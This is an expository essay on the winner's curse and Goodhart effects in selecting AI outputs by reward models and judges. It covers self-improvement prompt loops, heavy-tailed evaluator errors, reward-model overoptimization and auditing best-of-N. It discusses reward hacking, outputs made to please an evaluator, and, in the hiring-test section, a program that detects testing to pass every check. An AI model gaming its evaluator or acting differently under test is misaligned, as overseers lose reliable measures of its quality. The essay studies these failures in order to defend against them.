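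Breeders have used the same arithmetic since at least the 1930s, usually written as R = h²S. R is the response to selection (not the validity), h² is the share of the variation that parents pass on, and S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average. If the parents exceed the herd average by 100 units and h² is .36, their offspring will exceed it by 36, because the parents' advantage came partly from luck in feeding and weather, which calves don't inherit.

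James Smith and Robert Winkler brought the problem to business decisions in 2006 under the name of the optimizer's curse. In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and an analyst has an unbiased estimate of each with a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average .85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by .85, although no single estimate was biased. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because the best option then wins more often on merit. (Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced some of their simulated figures after finding a programming error, but this pattern survived.)

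The winner's curse affects how well a developer should expect the winner to perform, but it usually doesn't change which output to pick. If the same discount applies to every score, the ranking stays the same.

### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Selection can also happen repeatedly. In a growing class of AI systems, a model proposes a change to its own instructions, memory or tools, tests it on a small set of tasks, and keeps it if the score goes up. The same score often appears in the system's logs as the measure of progress.

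A lucky score can do damage here even with only one candidate. Suppose a rewrite of the instructions lowers accuracy by 10 points, and the small test measures changes with a standard error of 10 points. The rewrite will appear to be an improvement about 16 percent of the time, and in those cases the measured gain will average about 5 points. The loop will then record progress even though accuracy has fallen.

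Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how large the problem is in practice. They used small Qwen models on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school math problems (GSM8K). Each loop began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In every round, the model was given the current instruction and four of its own mistakes, and it wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored these on a fixed set of selection items and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. After 20 rounds, Hu and Tang compared the final score on the selection items with accuracy on 600 items the loop had never used.

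The main study followed a plan and hypotheses fixed in advance. It covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each size of selection set. With 16 selection items, the loops' final scores exceeded their accuracy on the 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points on average. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The reduction was statistically clear in three of the four combinations and fell just short of that on Banking77.

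On Banking77, loops with 16 items reported that accuracy had risen by 12.5 points. On the held-out items it had fallen by 0.6.

Most of the proposed rewrites were harmful, which made the winner's curse worse. In separate runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items, the first rewrite often helped, at least on TREC, but only 4 to 39 percent of later rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace. With 16 selection items, between 1 and 51 percent of the best candidate's measured advantage over the other rewrites in its round was real. The breeder's equation, adjusted because all four candidates are scored on the same items and against the same rival, predicted these percentages to within about 6 points on average. Using the actual distribution of effects instead of a bell curve cut the error to about 3 points.

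A larger selection set led to better instructions on TREC but made no clear difference on GSM8K. On TREC, the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 items to 24.2 with 256, and the larger model's rose from 14.0 to 20.4. On GSM8K, no version of the loop gained more than about 3 points.

One fix is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang derive a threshold for a single decision on fresh items. The measured gain should exceed −μe²/s², where μ is the average true effect of a proposal (negative when most are harmful), s is the standard deviation of true effects, and e is the standard deviation of the independent noise in each measurement. In a pilot with the smaller model on TREC, later rewrites had an average effect of −9.4 points, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the noise on 16 items is 10 points, the loop should accept a rewrite only when it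 gets at least three more of the 16 items right. On 256 items, where the noise would be 2.5 points, a gain of just over 1 point is enough.

Over complete runs, none of the stricter rules reliably beat the simple one. With 16 items, a rule based on this calculation ended 2.1 points behind simple acceptance, and a rule that chose a candidate on half the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points behind. Neither difference was statistically clear, and a benefit of a point or two could easily have gone undetected. A conventional significance test did much worse on TREC, finishing 7.4 points behind with the smaller model and 12.3 behind with the larger. It accepted only 3 changes in 16 runs, against 41 under the simple rule, so it rejected most of the real improvements along with the false ones.

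Hu and Tang offer a plausible reason for the simple rule's success. When an instruction wins partly by luck, the next candidate must beat its inflated score on the same items, so the rule becomes stricter without being changed. Consistent with this, the measured gains from changes accepted in the first round with 16 items were too high by 9.1 points on average, almost exactly what the model predicted. For changes that later replaced a previous winner, the measured gains were too high by only 5.2 points, while the model for fresh items would have predicted 9.7. The study did not isolate the cause, and the same effect could make a loop reject real improvements.

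The overstatement also occurs with a competent starting instruction and with a published program. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from a competent instruction, the reported gains in the four planned runs with 16 items averaged 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. GEPA, a published program that improves prompts by a similar process, reported a gain of 38.8 points on TREC with 16 items when the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 on Banking77 when the real gain was 1.2.

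But choosing on so few items did not make GEPA's prompts worse. With the same 2,250 scored answers, GEPA built about 91 candidate programs using a set of 16 items, compared with 9 using a set of 256, and the wider search seems to have made up for the noisier scores. The wider search did use more computing in total, because it called the prompt-writing model far more often. On TREC the real gain was 18.5 points with 16 items and 19.0 with 256. Small selection sets can therefore be a reasonable way to search, provided nobody takes the winning score as a measure of success. MIPROv2, another prompt optimizer, searches a fixed list of instructions, so it could not compensate this way. Its real gain on TREC was 5.8 points with 16 items and 11.4 with 256.

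These findings cover only short instructions and tasks with definite right answers. Hu and Tang did not test agents or programming, where variation between attempts would add noise and probably enlarge the winner's curse.

### Correcting the winner's score

The most dependable correction is to measure the winner again on items that were not used to choose it. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 such items, which added a tenth to the resources needed for a loop with 16 selection items. This removed the average bias, which had been 10.8 points across 151 runs. The typical error of a single run's reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, still about as large as the average real gain of 6.2. A developer needs several hundred fresh items to establish that a gain of a few points is real, and those items are no longer fresh once anyone uses their results for selection.

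Shrinking the score requires no extra evaluations. The developer estimates how much of the variation among candidates is real and pulls each score towards the average accordingly. In Hu and Tang's loops, estimating this from the loops' own records reduced the average bias to 0.7 points. The typical error was still 10.7 points, because the correction subtracted too much on TREC, where the gains were large and real, and too little on the other tasks. Shrinkage within a round also cannot detect an error that all the candidates share.

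Shrinkage can change which candidate ranks first if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 points. One candidate appears to gain 12 points on 16 items, with a standard error of 10, and another gains 8 points on 256 items, with a standard error of 2.5. Shrinkage multiplies the first gain by 25 / (25 + 100), or .20, and the second by 25 / (25 + 6.25), or .80. The expected gains are 2.4 and 6.4 points, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice.

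Some corrections provide a confidence interval for the winner instead of a single figure. An ordinary 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of an estimate, and it fails for a winner because it doesn't account for the selection. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, start from intervals wide enough to cover every candidate at once, then narrow them when some candidates are too far behind to be serious rivals. With 100 equally good candidates and independent normal errors, the starting intervals extend about 3.47 standard errors either side. If one candidate is far ahead of the rest, its interval approaches the ordinary one. Some earlier methods needed independent errors and didn't adjust for how close the candidates were. Others used the distribution of the scores given which candidate had won, and could produce extremely long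 intervals when several candidates were close.

Such an interval covers the score the winner would average over many fresh measurements. In the worked example, the judge would rescore the winner at 21 points above average, but the winner's true quality is 9 points above average. The interval does not correct for this gap because it accounts only for noise, and most of this judge's error is not noise.

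A developer should also decide what the corrected figure is for. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared corrections for experiments such as tests of rival web pages and found that no method was best for every purpose. Choosing on one part of the data and measuring on another gave the least biased estimate when the options were nearly equal, but the uncorrected score did best when they were far apart. Picking the uncorrected winner was also the best way to choose which option to deploy, since a correction that holds back data leaves less for finding the best option. Corrections also tend to make estimates more variable, so a manager who removes the bias may no longer be able to tell whether the winner beats what is already in use.

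Fresh data doesn't correct an estimate if the model used to produce it is inaccurate. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove this with a simple example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. A setting, such as a dose, can range from 0 to 1. The benefit rises steadily to 100 at a setting of .99, then drops to zero at 1. An analyst who fits a straight line through the origin gets an excellent fit, with a typical error of about 6 points. The line is highest at 1, so the analyst chooses 1, expecting a benefit of 99.5 and getting none. A second analyst with entirely separate data would fit the same line and predict the same benefit. Splitting the sample doesn't help because it removes errors that differ between samples, and this error is the same in both.

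To see how much this could matter in a realistic case, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, designed so that no method could raise employment above what random assignment would achieve. When they evaluated assignments the usual way, with predictions from a fitted model, they still estimated gains of around 60 percent. Published estimates for real programs ranged from 22 to 75 percent. The simulation doesn't show that those gains were false, and one of the research groups has since produced estimates that don't depend on such predictions. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, 53 estimated the gains with a model's predictions, and 35 of those used the same model that had made the decisions.

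An AI developer splits the sample in a similar way by selecting answers with one reward model and checking them with another trained on separate examples of the same kind. If both models overrate long answers, the check will show a gain that isn't there. Hu and Tang's held-out items worked because the true standard was whether the answers were right.

The developer therefore needs to apply the true standard to the selected outputs, and a large gain takes few labels to check. Suppose the judge picks the best of 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, and experts rate each winner alongside a random answer to the same prompt, without knowing which is which. If the judge's validity is .60, the normal model is right, and the experts' ratings are accurate, the winners should be better by about 1.50 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about .36. A measured gain of .80 would be a clear sign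 that the judge's validity is lower than .60 or that its scores predict quality less well at the top of the scale than in the middle.

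## Find where stricter selection stops helping

Quality can rise with score across almost all of a pool and then collapse among the highest scores. Suppose a judge ranks programs well except for one in a hundred, which contains a trick that earns a top score but makes the program useless. Let u be the share of the pool that scores lower than a given output, and let Q(u) be the expected quality at that rank. In this example, Q(u) = u up to u = 0.99 and zero above it.

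If outputs of the same rank have the same quality, rank and quality correlate at .94, higher than the correlation for any judge in Landesberg's study. Most developers would trust such a judge. To see what it does under selection, note that the winner of best-of-N ranks below u only if all N outputs do, which has probability u^N. The winner's rank therefore has the density Nu^(N−1), and its expected quality is

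V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

Ranks above .99 contribute nothing to the integral, so it equals N/(N + 1) × .99^(N+1). The first factor is what a flawless ranking would give, and it approaches 1 as N grows. Meanwhile .99^(N+1), which is close to the chance that none of the N programs is useless, falls towards zero.

| N | 1 | 4 | 10 | 32 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner is useless | 1% | 4% | 10% | 28% | 47% | 63% |
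| Expected quality of the winner | .49 | .76 | .81 | .70 | .51 | .36 |

Quality peaks at best-of-9 or best-of-10, and from N = 69 onwards the judge's pick is worse than a random one. Selecting too strictly also lowers quality when the developer keeps a share of the pool. Average quality is highest, at .86, for the top 14 percent and falls to zero for the top 1 percent.

This is a loss of gain, and a validity check on a random sample of 50 labelled outputs would probably miss it.

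### Why the largest errors decide the outcome

An output can get an extreme score because it is very good or because its score includes a very large error. Suppose half the outputs are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0, and each score is the quality plus an error unrelated to quality. An output that scores 6 is then either a good one with an error of 5 or a bad one with an error of 6. Which is more likely depends on the error tail, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

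The table compares three kinds of error, each with a scale of 1. Normal errors become rarer at an accelerating rate. Laplace errors become rarer by the same proportion with each extra unit. Student's t distribution is heavy-tailed, so the proportion shrinks and very large errors are only slightly rarer than large ones. (Its "degrees of freedom" set how heavy the tail is, with fewer meaning heavier.)

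| Chance that the output is good | Score of 3 | Score of 6 | Score of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | 92% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| Laplace errors | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t errors, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 66% | 53% |

If errors are normal, a higher score is always better evidence. If they follow a Laplace distribution, a score of 30 is no better evidence than a score of 3. If they are heavy-tailed, a score of 30 is worse evidence than a score of 3, because an error of 30 is almost as common as an error of 29, so it is almost impossible to tell from the score which kind of output received it.

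In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that this pattern holds whenever quality has an upper and a lower limit and the errors are independent of it. As N grows, the winner's expected quality approaches the best possible quality under normal errors, levels off somewhere above the pool's average under Laplace errors, and returns to the pool's average under heavy-tailed errors. In the heavy-tailed case, a best value of N exists if some value of N beats a random pick. Mixing even a few heavy-tailed errors into otherwise normal ones eventually returns the winner's expected quality to the pool's average, though this happens at a larger N when the heavy-tailed errors are rarer.

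*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved related results for keeping every output above a score threshold, without requiring an upper limit on quality. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to where it started. If the errors' tail is lighter than any exponential curve and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. These theorems describe only what happens at very high thresholds, so they don't locate the point where average quality starts to fall or guarantee that there is only one such point.

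*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that grew into that paper, explains why quality improves at first. Under moderate selection, the outputs above the threshold include many good ones with ordinary errors. As the threshold rises, good outputs become rare faster than large errors do. One commenter on the post thought "catastrophic" was a poor name for quality returning to where it began. The reply was that if an alignment method leaves the model no better than before, that is a bad outcome for the developer.

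### Useless selection and harmful selection

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the law by the correlation between score and true quality among the top-scoring outputs. In the weak form, the correlation falls to zero and further selection is useless. In the strong form, it becomes negative and further selection lowers quality.

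When quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has the same kind of tail as the Laplace, the correlation reaches exactly zero and quality stops rising. When quality and errors are both normally distributed, the correlation approaches zero but never reaches it, as the range restriction formula also predicts. When the errors follow a heavy-tailed power law, the correlation turns negative and quality falls back to the pool's average.

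They conclude from the power-law case that the smallest share a developer can safely keep is roughly √(1/R² − 1), where R is the validity in the pool. With a validity of .9, they write, nobody should be more selective than the top 49 percent (the formula gives 48). With .99 the limit is 14 percent, and keeping the top 1 percent safely would require a validity of .99995. If this held generally, nearly all the selection that AI developers and employers do would be harmful.

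The rule depends on several assumptions. It requires evenly spread quality and power-law errors, and it comes from an approximation for validities very close to 1, which .9 is not. The derivation also gives quality a variance of 1, although a quantity spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12, and this makes the errors larger than the stated validity implies. Redoing the calculation exactly for a validity of .9, with the correct variance and the power law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in their own illustration, gives these averages:

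| Share kept | 100% | 48% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality, power-law errors | .50 | .75 | .90 | .78 | .63 |

Even when the errors are chosen to be dangerous, stricter selection keeps helping until about the top 10 percent. A developer who kept the top 48 percent would give up more than a third of the available gain. Keeping only the top 0.1 percent would lose most of the gain but still do better than choosing at random.

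If quality and errors are both normally distributed, stricter selection never stops helping. At a validity of .9, the average quality of the top-scoring 1 percent is more than three times as far above the pool's average as that of the top-scoring 49 percent.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a case in which harm begins much later than the rule predicts. Quality follows a power law with a lighter tail than the errors, and validity is so high that the rule's limit is one output in 256, but selection starts to do harm only at about one in 4 million. If quality has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top outputs rises towards 1. With the same validity, selection could therefore start to do harm at the top tenth, at the top millionth or never, so a correlation alone isn't enough to set a limit on selection.

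In their computer calculations for log-normal errors, whose tail is heavy but lighter than a power law's, quality rose, fell and then rose again to a new high. They warn that these calculations may be unreliable. The theorem of Gui and colleagues also covers log-normal errors and implies that quality must eventually return to the average, so any second rise is temporary.

### Errors that depend on quality

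All of these results except the opening example assume that an evaluator makes the same kinds of error on good and bad outputs. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* found this implausible. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but be completely fooled by a skilfully manipulative one, so the expert's error depends on the kind of proposal.

Without the assumption, even normal errors can be harmful. Suppose half the outputs in a pool are good, with an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and half are bad, with an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. An output that scores 1 has a 69 percent chance of being good. That chance falls to 45 percent at a score of 3, 14 percent at 4, and under 2 percent at 5. Good outputs score higher on average, but nearly all of the extreme scores belong to bad ones. Yano and colleagues used the same situation to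 derive their condition for when more sampling hurts.

Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if errors are normal and their standard deviation is largest at one level of quality, best-of-N converges on that level as N grows. When the worst outputs have the most variable scores, extreme selection therefore picks the worst outputs, leaving the developer worse off than picking at random. Independent errors can at most cancel the benefit of selection in the long run. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the damage has no limit if quality has no lower limit and the error tail gets heavier as quality gets worse.

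Making an evaluator more accurate on excellent outputs can also backfire. The post gives the example of quality that follows a normal distribution, with errors only on outputs within one standard deviation of the average. Since errors on the best outputs are zero, none of them receives an inflated score, and middling outputs with lucky errors take over the top of the ranking. If the same errors had applied to every output, selection would have raised quality without limit. (The post puts the limiting quality at average. It should be one standard deviation above, because the better of the middling outputs need slightly less luck.)

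El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a less abstract case, in which a system recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the system has already shown. The measure used to choose among versions of the system underestimated how far those tastes would shift. Across 100,000 versions, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. Yet the version it ranked highest scored only 986 on satisfaction, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

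### What the simulations add

Gui and colleagues ran simulations to see when these long-run results appear at practical values of N. They combined three distributions of quality with nine kinds of error and six correlations between score and quality, from .5 to .95. For each of the 162 combinations, they drew 20,000 pools of 512 candidates.

Of the 54 combinations that match the theory most closely, where quality was evenly spread between two limits, 24 showed a clear decline by N = 512. All 24 had Student's t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, and those errors caused a decline at every correlation. Normal and Laplace errors never caused one. When the t errors had 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, although according to the theory it must eventually fall.

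A higher correlation delayed the decline in quality but did not prevent it. Under the heaviest-tailed errors, quality peaked at N = 12 when the correlation was .5 and at N = 32 when it was .95. By N = 512, it had fallen from its peak by .50 of a standard deviation at the lower correlation and .30 at the higher. An evaluator with a correlation of only .5 but normal errors kept improving up to N = 512. A developer who planned to use a large N would do better with the evaluator with normal errors than a comparison of correlations suggests.

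In twelve further combinations, the errors were normally distributed, but their spread depended on output quality. When the best outputs had the most variable scores, quality rose across the whole range of N. When the worst outputs had the most variable scores, quality eventually declined in four of the six cases, after peaking at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32. In the worst of these, best-of-512 gave lower quality than random selection. The evaluator with the peak at N = 32 had a rank accuracy of .83 (it ordered about 83 percent of pairs correctly), which most developers would consider good.

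### One peak or several

According to a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), true quality under best-of-N changes direction at most once as N increases, so a developer looking for the best N has at most one turning point to find. Quality may improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline steadily.

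The theorem doesn't hold in general. Suppose that outputs are worthless in the lower half of the ranking, perfect from there to the 90th percentile, worthless again up to the 99.9th, and perfect above that. Expected quality under best-of-N, V(N), rises to .61 at N = 3, falls to about .05 near N = 45, and then climbs to .63 by N = 1,000. Gui and colleagues supply the condition the theorem needs. V(N) can't have more turns than Q(u), the quality at rank u, so it has a single peak if quality rises with rank and then falls. The developer can then stop at the first N where one more output doesn't help.

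This condition may not hold for a mixture of prompts. If quality starts to fall early in the ranking for hard prompts and late for easy ones, the average over all prompts may have several turns even though each prompt's curve has only one. Separate curves for hard and easy prompts would then be more useful than a combined one.

Khalaf and colleagues tested for this decline using 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, all from a small language model. They treated an established reward model, trained on human preferences, as the true standard and trained much smaller reward models to predict its choices. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as N increased. Where a small reward model disagreed with the standard throughout, it was best not to select at all. The small reward models were weak by design, with 44 million parameters each and, in some runs, deliberately wrong labels for a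 quarter of their training data. The experiment shows that the decline can happen with trained reward models, but it doesn't show how often it happens with good ones.

### The 2022 experiments that set expectations

Khalaf and colleagues took this design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Human labels for so many outputs would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues also treated one reward model's scores as the ground truth and trained other models to imitate it. As they selected outputs more strictly on the imitators' scores, the ground-truth scores of the selected outputs rose and then fell. Many researchers came to regard this pattern as normal for reward models.

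The study described best-of-N with the curve d(a − bd), where a and b are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection moves the outputs from what the model usually writes. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on that divergence for best-of-N, ln N − (N − 1)/N. At that limit, d is 1.90 for N = 100 and 2.87 for N = 10,000, so taking 100 times as many samples increases d by only about half. Any curve of this form with a positive b eventually turns down, so a developer who fits one to early results and extrapolates has assumed a decline without finding evidence for it.

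Gao and colleagues also reported a result for well-behaved errors, and Kwa and colleagues generalized one of its consequences into their theorem about light tails. Later theory has found that the decline depends on certain conditions. Aminian and colleagues cite a proof by Huang and others that, for a fixed amount of error in the reward model, best-of-N performs worse at large N. But that amount is an average, and normally distributed errors of the same average size would not cause this decline.

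The 2022 study could not establish which kind of error real evaluators make. Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence in the scores of a reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. Its scores for 16,000 short texts by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores for 30,000 strings of random text were harder to classify. When they searched for strings with extreme scores, they found no large outliers. They took this as a sign, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed too, and they doubted that the errors are independent of quality.

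### Real reward models rarely declined, except on code

Gui and colleagues tested the question directly, with answers that a program could mark as right or wrong. They used a public collection of answers written by four language models, with 32 answers to each of about 500 prompts in each of five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions and programming. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 pairings of a reward model with a task.

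For each pairing, they compared the four highest-scored answers to each prompt with all 32 answers. In 59 of the 65 pairings, the top four were correct at least as often as the average answer. In the other six, all in programming, the top four were correct less often.

| Reward model, on programming | Pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Loss in correctness by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
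| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. For four of the others, it was best not to select at all. None of the six ranked more than 54 percent of pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50. These evaluators don't work on code at any level of selection, and an ordinary check of their validity on code would have shown this for all six. The collection contained no evaluator with good overall validity and a bad top percentile, which would be a greater concern.

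This result is reassuring, but it covers only 32 answers per prompt, so it doesn't show what would happen with best-of-1,000. The answers also came from 2024 models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and newer models may make mistakes that are harder for a reward model to spot.

The incorrect programs with top scores tended to look more professional than other incorrect programs. They were about 13 percent longer, and more of them ran without syntax errors, documented the required function and came with an explanation, but fewer included examples or tests. Gui and colleagues stress that these differences are descriptive and may not have caused the high scores.

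The same reward model could also be safe with one source of answers and harmful with another. When Eurus-7B scored programs by Llama 3 8B, the four programs it scored highest were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average, but with programs by Claude 3 Haiku, they were correct 12.7 points less often. An audit, like a recovery figure, therefore has to use the developer's own outputs.

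Gui and colleagues also tested which measures would have predicted problems with stricter selection, grading each on a scale where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The quality of the top four answers scored .983 and plain accuracy in ranking pairs scored .972, a difference too small to be meaningful. The spread of the highest scores, which needs no labels, scored only .355. This weakens the case for assuming that errors are harmless when the scores look normal, since a histogram of scores doesn't show whether the highest-scoring outputs are good.

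### A failure caused by formatting

Gui and colleagues found one failure in a separate mathematics experiment. They had the language model Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 test, then scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models were given both problem and answer, none showed a clear decline by N = 256. When they were given only the answer, three still showed none. With the fourth, Tulu-3 8B, the correctness of the selected answers peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points at N = 256 (95 percent confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8).

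Hiding the problem makes an answer hard to judge, but that doesn't seem to explain the clear decline. When Gui and colleagues gave Tulu the answers again with a short note in place of the problem, the clear decline disappeared, even though the note added no information about the problem. Attaching the wrong problem to each answer didn't produce a clear decline either.

Format was probably the important difference. Reward models are designed to score conversations in which a user asks and an assistant replies. The answer-only test presented the answer as if the user had written it, while the placeholder put it back in the assistant's position. Tulu's answers in the top 1 percent were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than average in the answer-only test and 5.0 points more often with the placeholder.

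This kind of mistake is easy to make when connecting an evaluator to a new system, and it doesn't produce an error message. But it lowered Tulu's accuracy on pairs from 74 to 58 percent, so a routine check would have caught it. On a second set of problems from the easier GSM8K test, the same format caused no clear decline.

### How to audit the top of the scale

The procedure that Gui and colleagues used is practical for any developer who can label many outputs cheaply:

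1. Collect K outputs for each of several hundred prompts, using the model, prompts and scoring format planned for real use. K must be at least as large as the largest N under consideration.
2. Score every output and label every output by the true standard.
3. Sort each prompt's outputs by score and calculate the average quality at each rank over all prompts. Outputs with tied scores share their average.
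4. Calculate the best-of-N curve for every N from 1 to K. For one value of N, the output at rank j from the bottom has the weight C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This weight is the share of all possible draws of N outputs in which that output wins.
5. On half of the prompts, compare the average quality of the top eighth with that of the whole pool. If the top eighth is worse, cap N at the peak of the curve. If it isn't, leave N alone.
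6. Measure what the cap gains on the other half of the prompts, then swap the halves and repeat.

The pool of eight answers from the start illustrates step 4. From lowest to highest score, their true qualities are 14, 9, 10, 17, 12, 19, 20 and 15. For N = 2 there are 28 possible draws. The top-scored answer is selected in 7 of them, the next in 6, and so on, so the average true quality of the selected answer is 16.0.

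| N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 14.5 | 16.0 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 16.6 | 16.2 | 15.6 | 15.0 |

The curve peaks at N = 4 only because this one prompt's top-scored answer is mediocre. If a curve averaged over several hundred prompts had the same shape, that would be a reason to stop at 4. Steps 5 and 6 split the prompts to guard against the winner's curse, since the peak of a noisy curve is the highest of several estimates and so tends to be too high.

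In the tests on real reward models, this cap raised correctness over best-of-32 by 9.2 points in the six bad pairings and by 0.9 points across all 65 pairings. A more cautious selection rule did about as well. The audit depends only on the order of the scores, so the spacing between them doesn't affect the result.

Labelling 32 outputs for each of 500 prompts takes 16,000 labels, which is fine for a program that checks answers but too expensive for experts. Experts can test the effect of selection more cheaply by rating two outputs for each of 100 prompts, the one the evaluation scores highest among the first 8 and the one it scores highest among the first 32, without knowing which is which. This takes at most 200 ratings and measures whether quality is higher at 32 than at 8, but it won't show where quality peaks.

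### Why the audit stops at the size of the pool

An audit with 32 outputs per prompt can't establish that an evaluator is still valid at best-of-33, let alone best-of-1,000, because best-of-N depends mostly on the top 1/N of the ranking. Suppose an evaluator gives its highest scores to a useless kind of output that occurs once in 10,000. The chance that N outputs include at least one is 0.3 percent for N = 32 and 2.5 percent for N = 256, so the curve would show little sign of the problem in any affordable audit. For N = 10,000, the chance is 63 percent.

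Gui and colleagues prove this. For any best-of-N curve measured up to pool size K, and any margin of error, there is another evaluator whose curve stays within that margin up to K and then returns to the average quality of its pool. Using more prompts makes the measured part of the curve more precise but doesn't extend it past K. Checking best-of-1,000 by results therefore requires pools of at least 1,000.

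A developer who must go further needs some reason to believe that the errors have light tails. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting, on a logarithmic scale, the share of incorrect outputs that score above each level. The plot bends downwards more and more steeply if the errors are normal, is a straight line if they are Laplace, and flattens out if they are heavy-tailed. This is better evidence than a plot of all scores, because it separates the incorrect outputs from the rest. But it too ends at the highest score in the data, and with only 32 answers per prompt, they didn't attempt it. Where the curve has already levelled off or the errors look heavy-tailed, they advise stopping near the best N observed.

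### Hiring tests at the top of the range

Employers who hire from the top of a list also assume that higher scores keep predicting better performance. Coward and Sackett (1990) tested this assumption using 174 studies that compared workers' scores on a US government aptitude test with their performance. They found departures from a straight-line relation about as often as chance would produce them.

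Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011) found that higher scores continued to go with better performance at the top of the range, using large sets of records from education and the US Army. They were testing a claim often made by critics of testing, that ability matters only up to a point, beyond which everyone is good enough.

This is good evidence for hiring, but it covers much milder selection than AI developers can apply. A study of 200 workers includes about two from the top 1 percent, too few to show whether validity collapses there. Even a set of 100,000 students has only 100 in the top thousandth, the range from which best-of-1,000 selection usually picks.

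Aptitude tests also limit the effect of any one error, because a score adds up answers to many separate questions and a lucky guess on one is worth only one mark. The total error is a sum of many small errors, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution, under which stricter selection keeps helping. An AI judge that gives a whole answer a single score lacks this protection, because one misreading can move an output from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The hiring evidence is more relevant to an evaluator that adds up many separate checks, such as a suite of 200 small tests for a program, but only if the checks fail independently. They don't fail independently if the program can detect that it is being tested, because it can then pass all 200.

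## Check whether outputs were produced to please the evaluator

An audit of the top-ranked outputs applies only to one model answering one set of prompts. Developers also use an evaluator's scores to change what the model produces, either by training it to make high-scoring outputs more likely or by rewriting its prompt until the scores go up. Validity measured on the old outputs may not hold for the new ones.

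Suppose that of every 100 answers a judge scores at 80 points, 90 are good and 10 are bad answers that the judge overrates because they sound confident. If the developer only selects among this model's answers by score, an answer with 80 points still has a 90 percent chance of being good, however strict the selection, because selection changes only how many answers with each score are kept. Now suppose the developer trains the model on its highest-scoring answers, and the bad but confident answers become ten times as common. There are now 100 bad answers for every 90 good ones at 80 points, so the chance that such an answer is good falls to 47 percent, even though the judge hasn't changed.

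The range restriction formulas work because selecting on a score does not change the quality of the outputs at each score. Training can change the relation between score and quality. When it does, no value of u gives the right correction, so the developer has to label outputs from the new pool.

### Applicants who fake

Employers have the same problem with personality questionnaires. An applicant who guesses that the employer wants organised people can claim to be organised, which psychologists call faking. According to *What if applicants fake their responses?* (Seitz et al., 2025), faking pushes scores on desirable traits towards the top of the scale, where they bunch. It also changes how applicants rank, because some fake more than others.

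In *Faking and Selection*, Mueller-Hanson, Heggestad and Thornton (2003) tested how faking affects hiring decisions. They gave a measure of achievement motivation to a control group and to a group with an incentive to score well, then had both groups do a performance task. Among high scorers, prediction errors were larger in the incentive group. When only a small share of people was selected, those in the incentive group were more likely to be chosen than those in the control group, and they performed worse on average.

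A calculation using the judge with validity .60 shows why small selection ratios are the most vulnerable. Assume that pleasing the judge raises the scores of 5 percent of outputs by two standard deviations without changing their quality.

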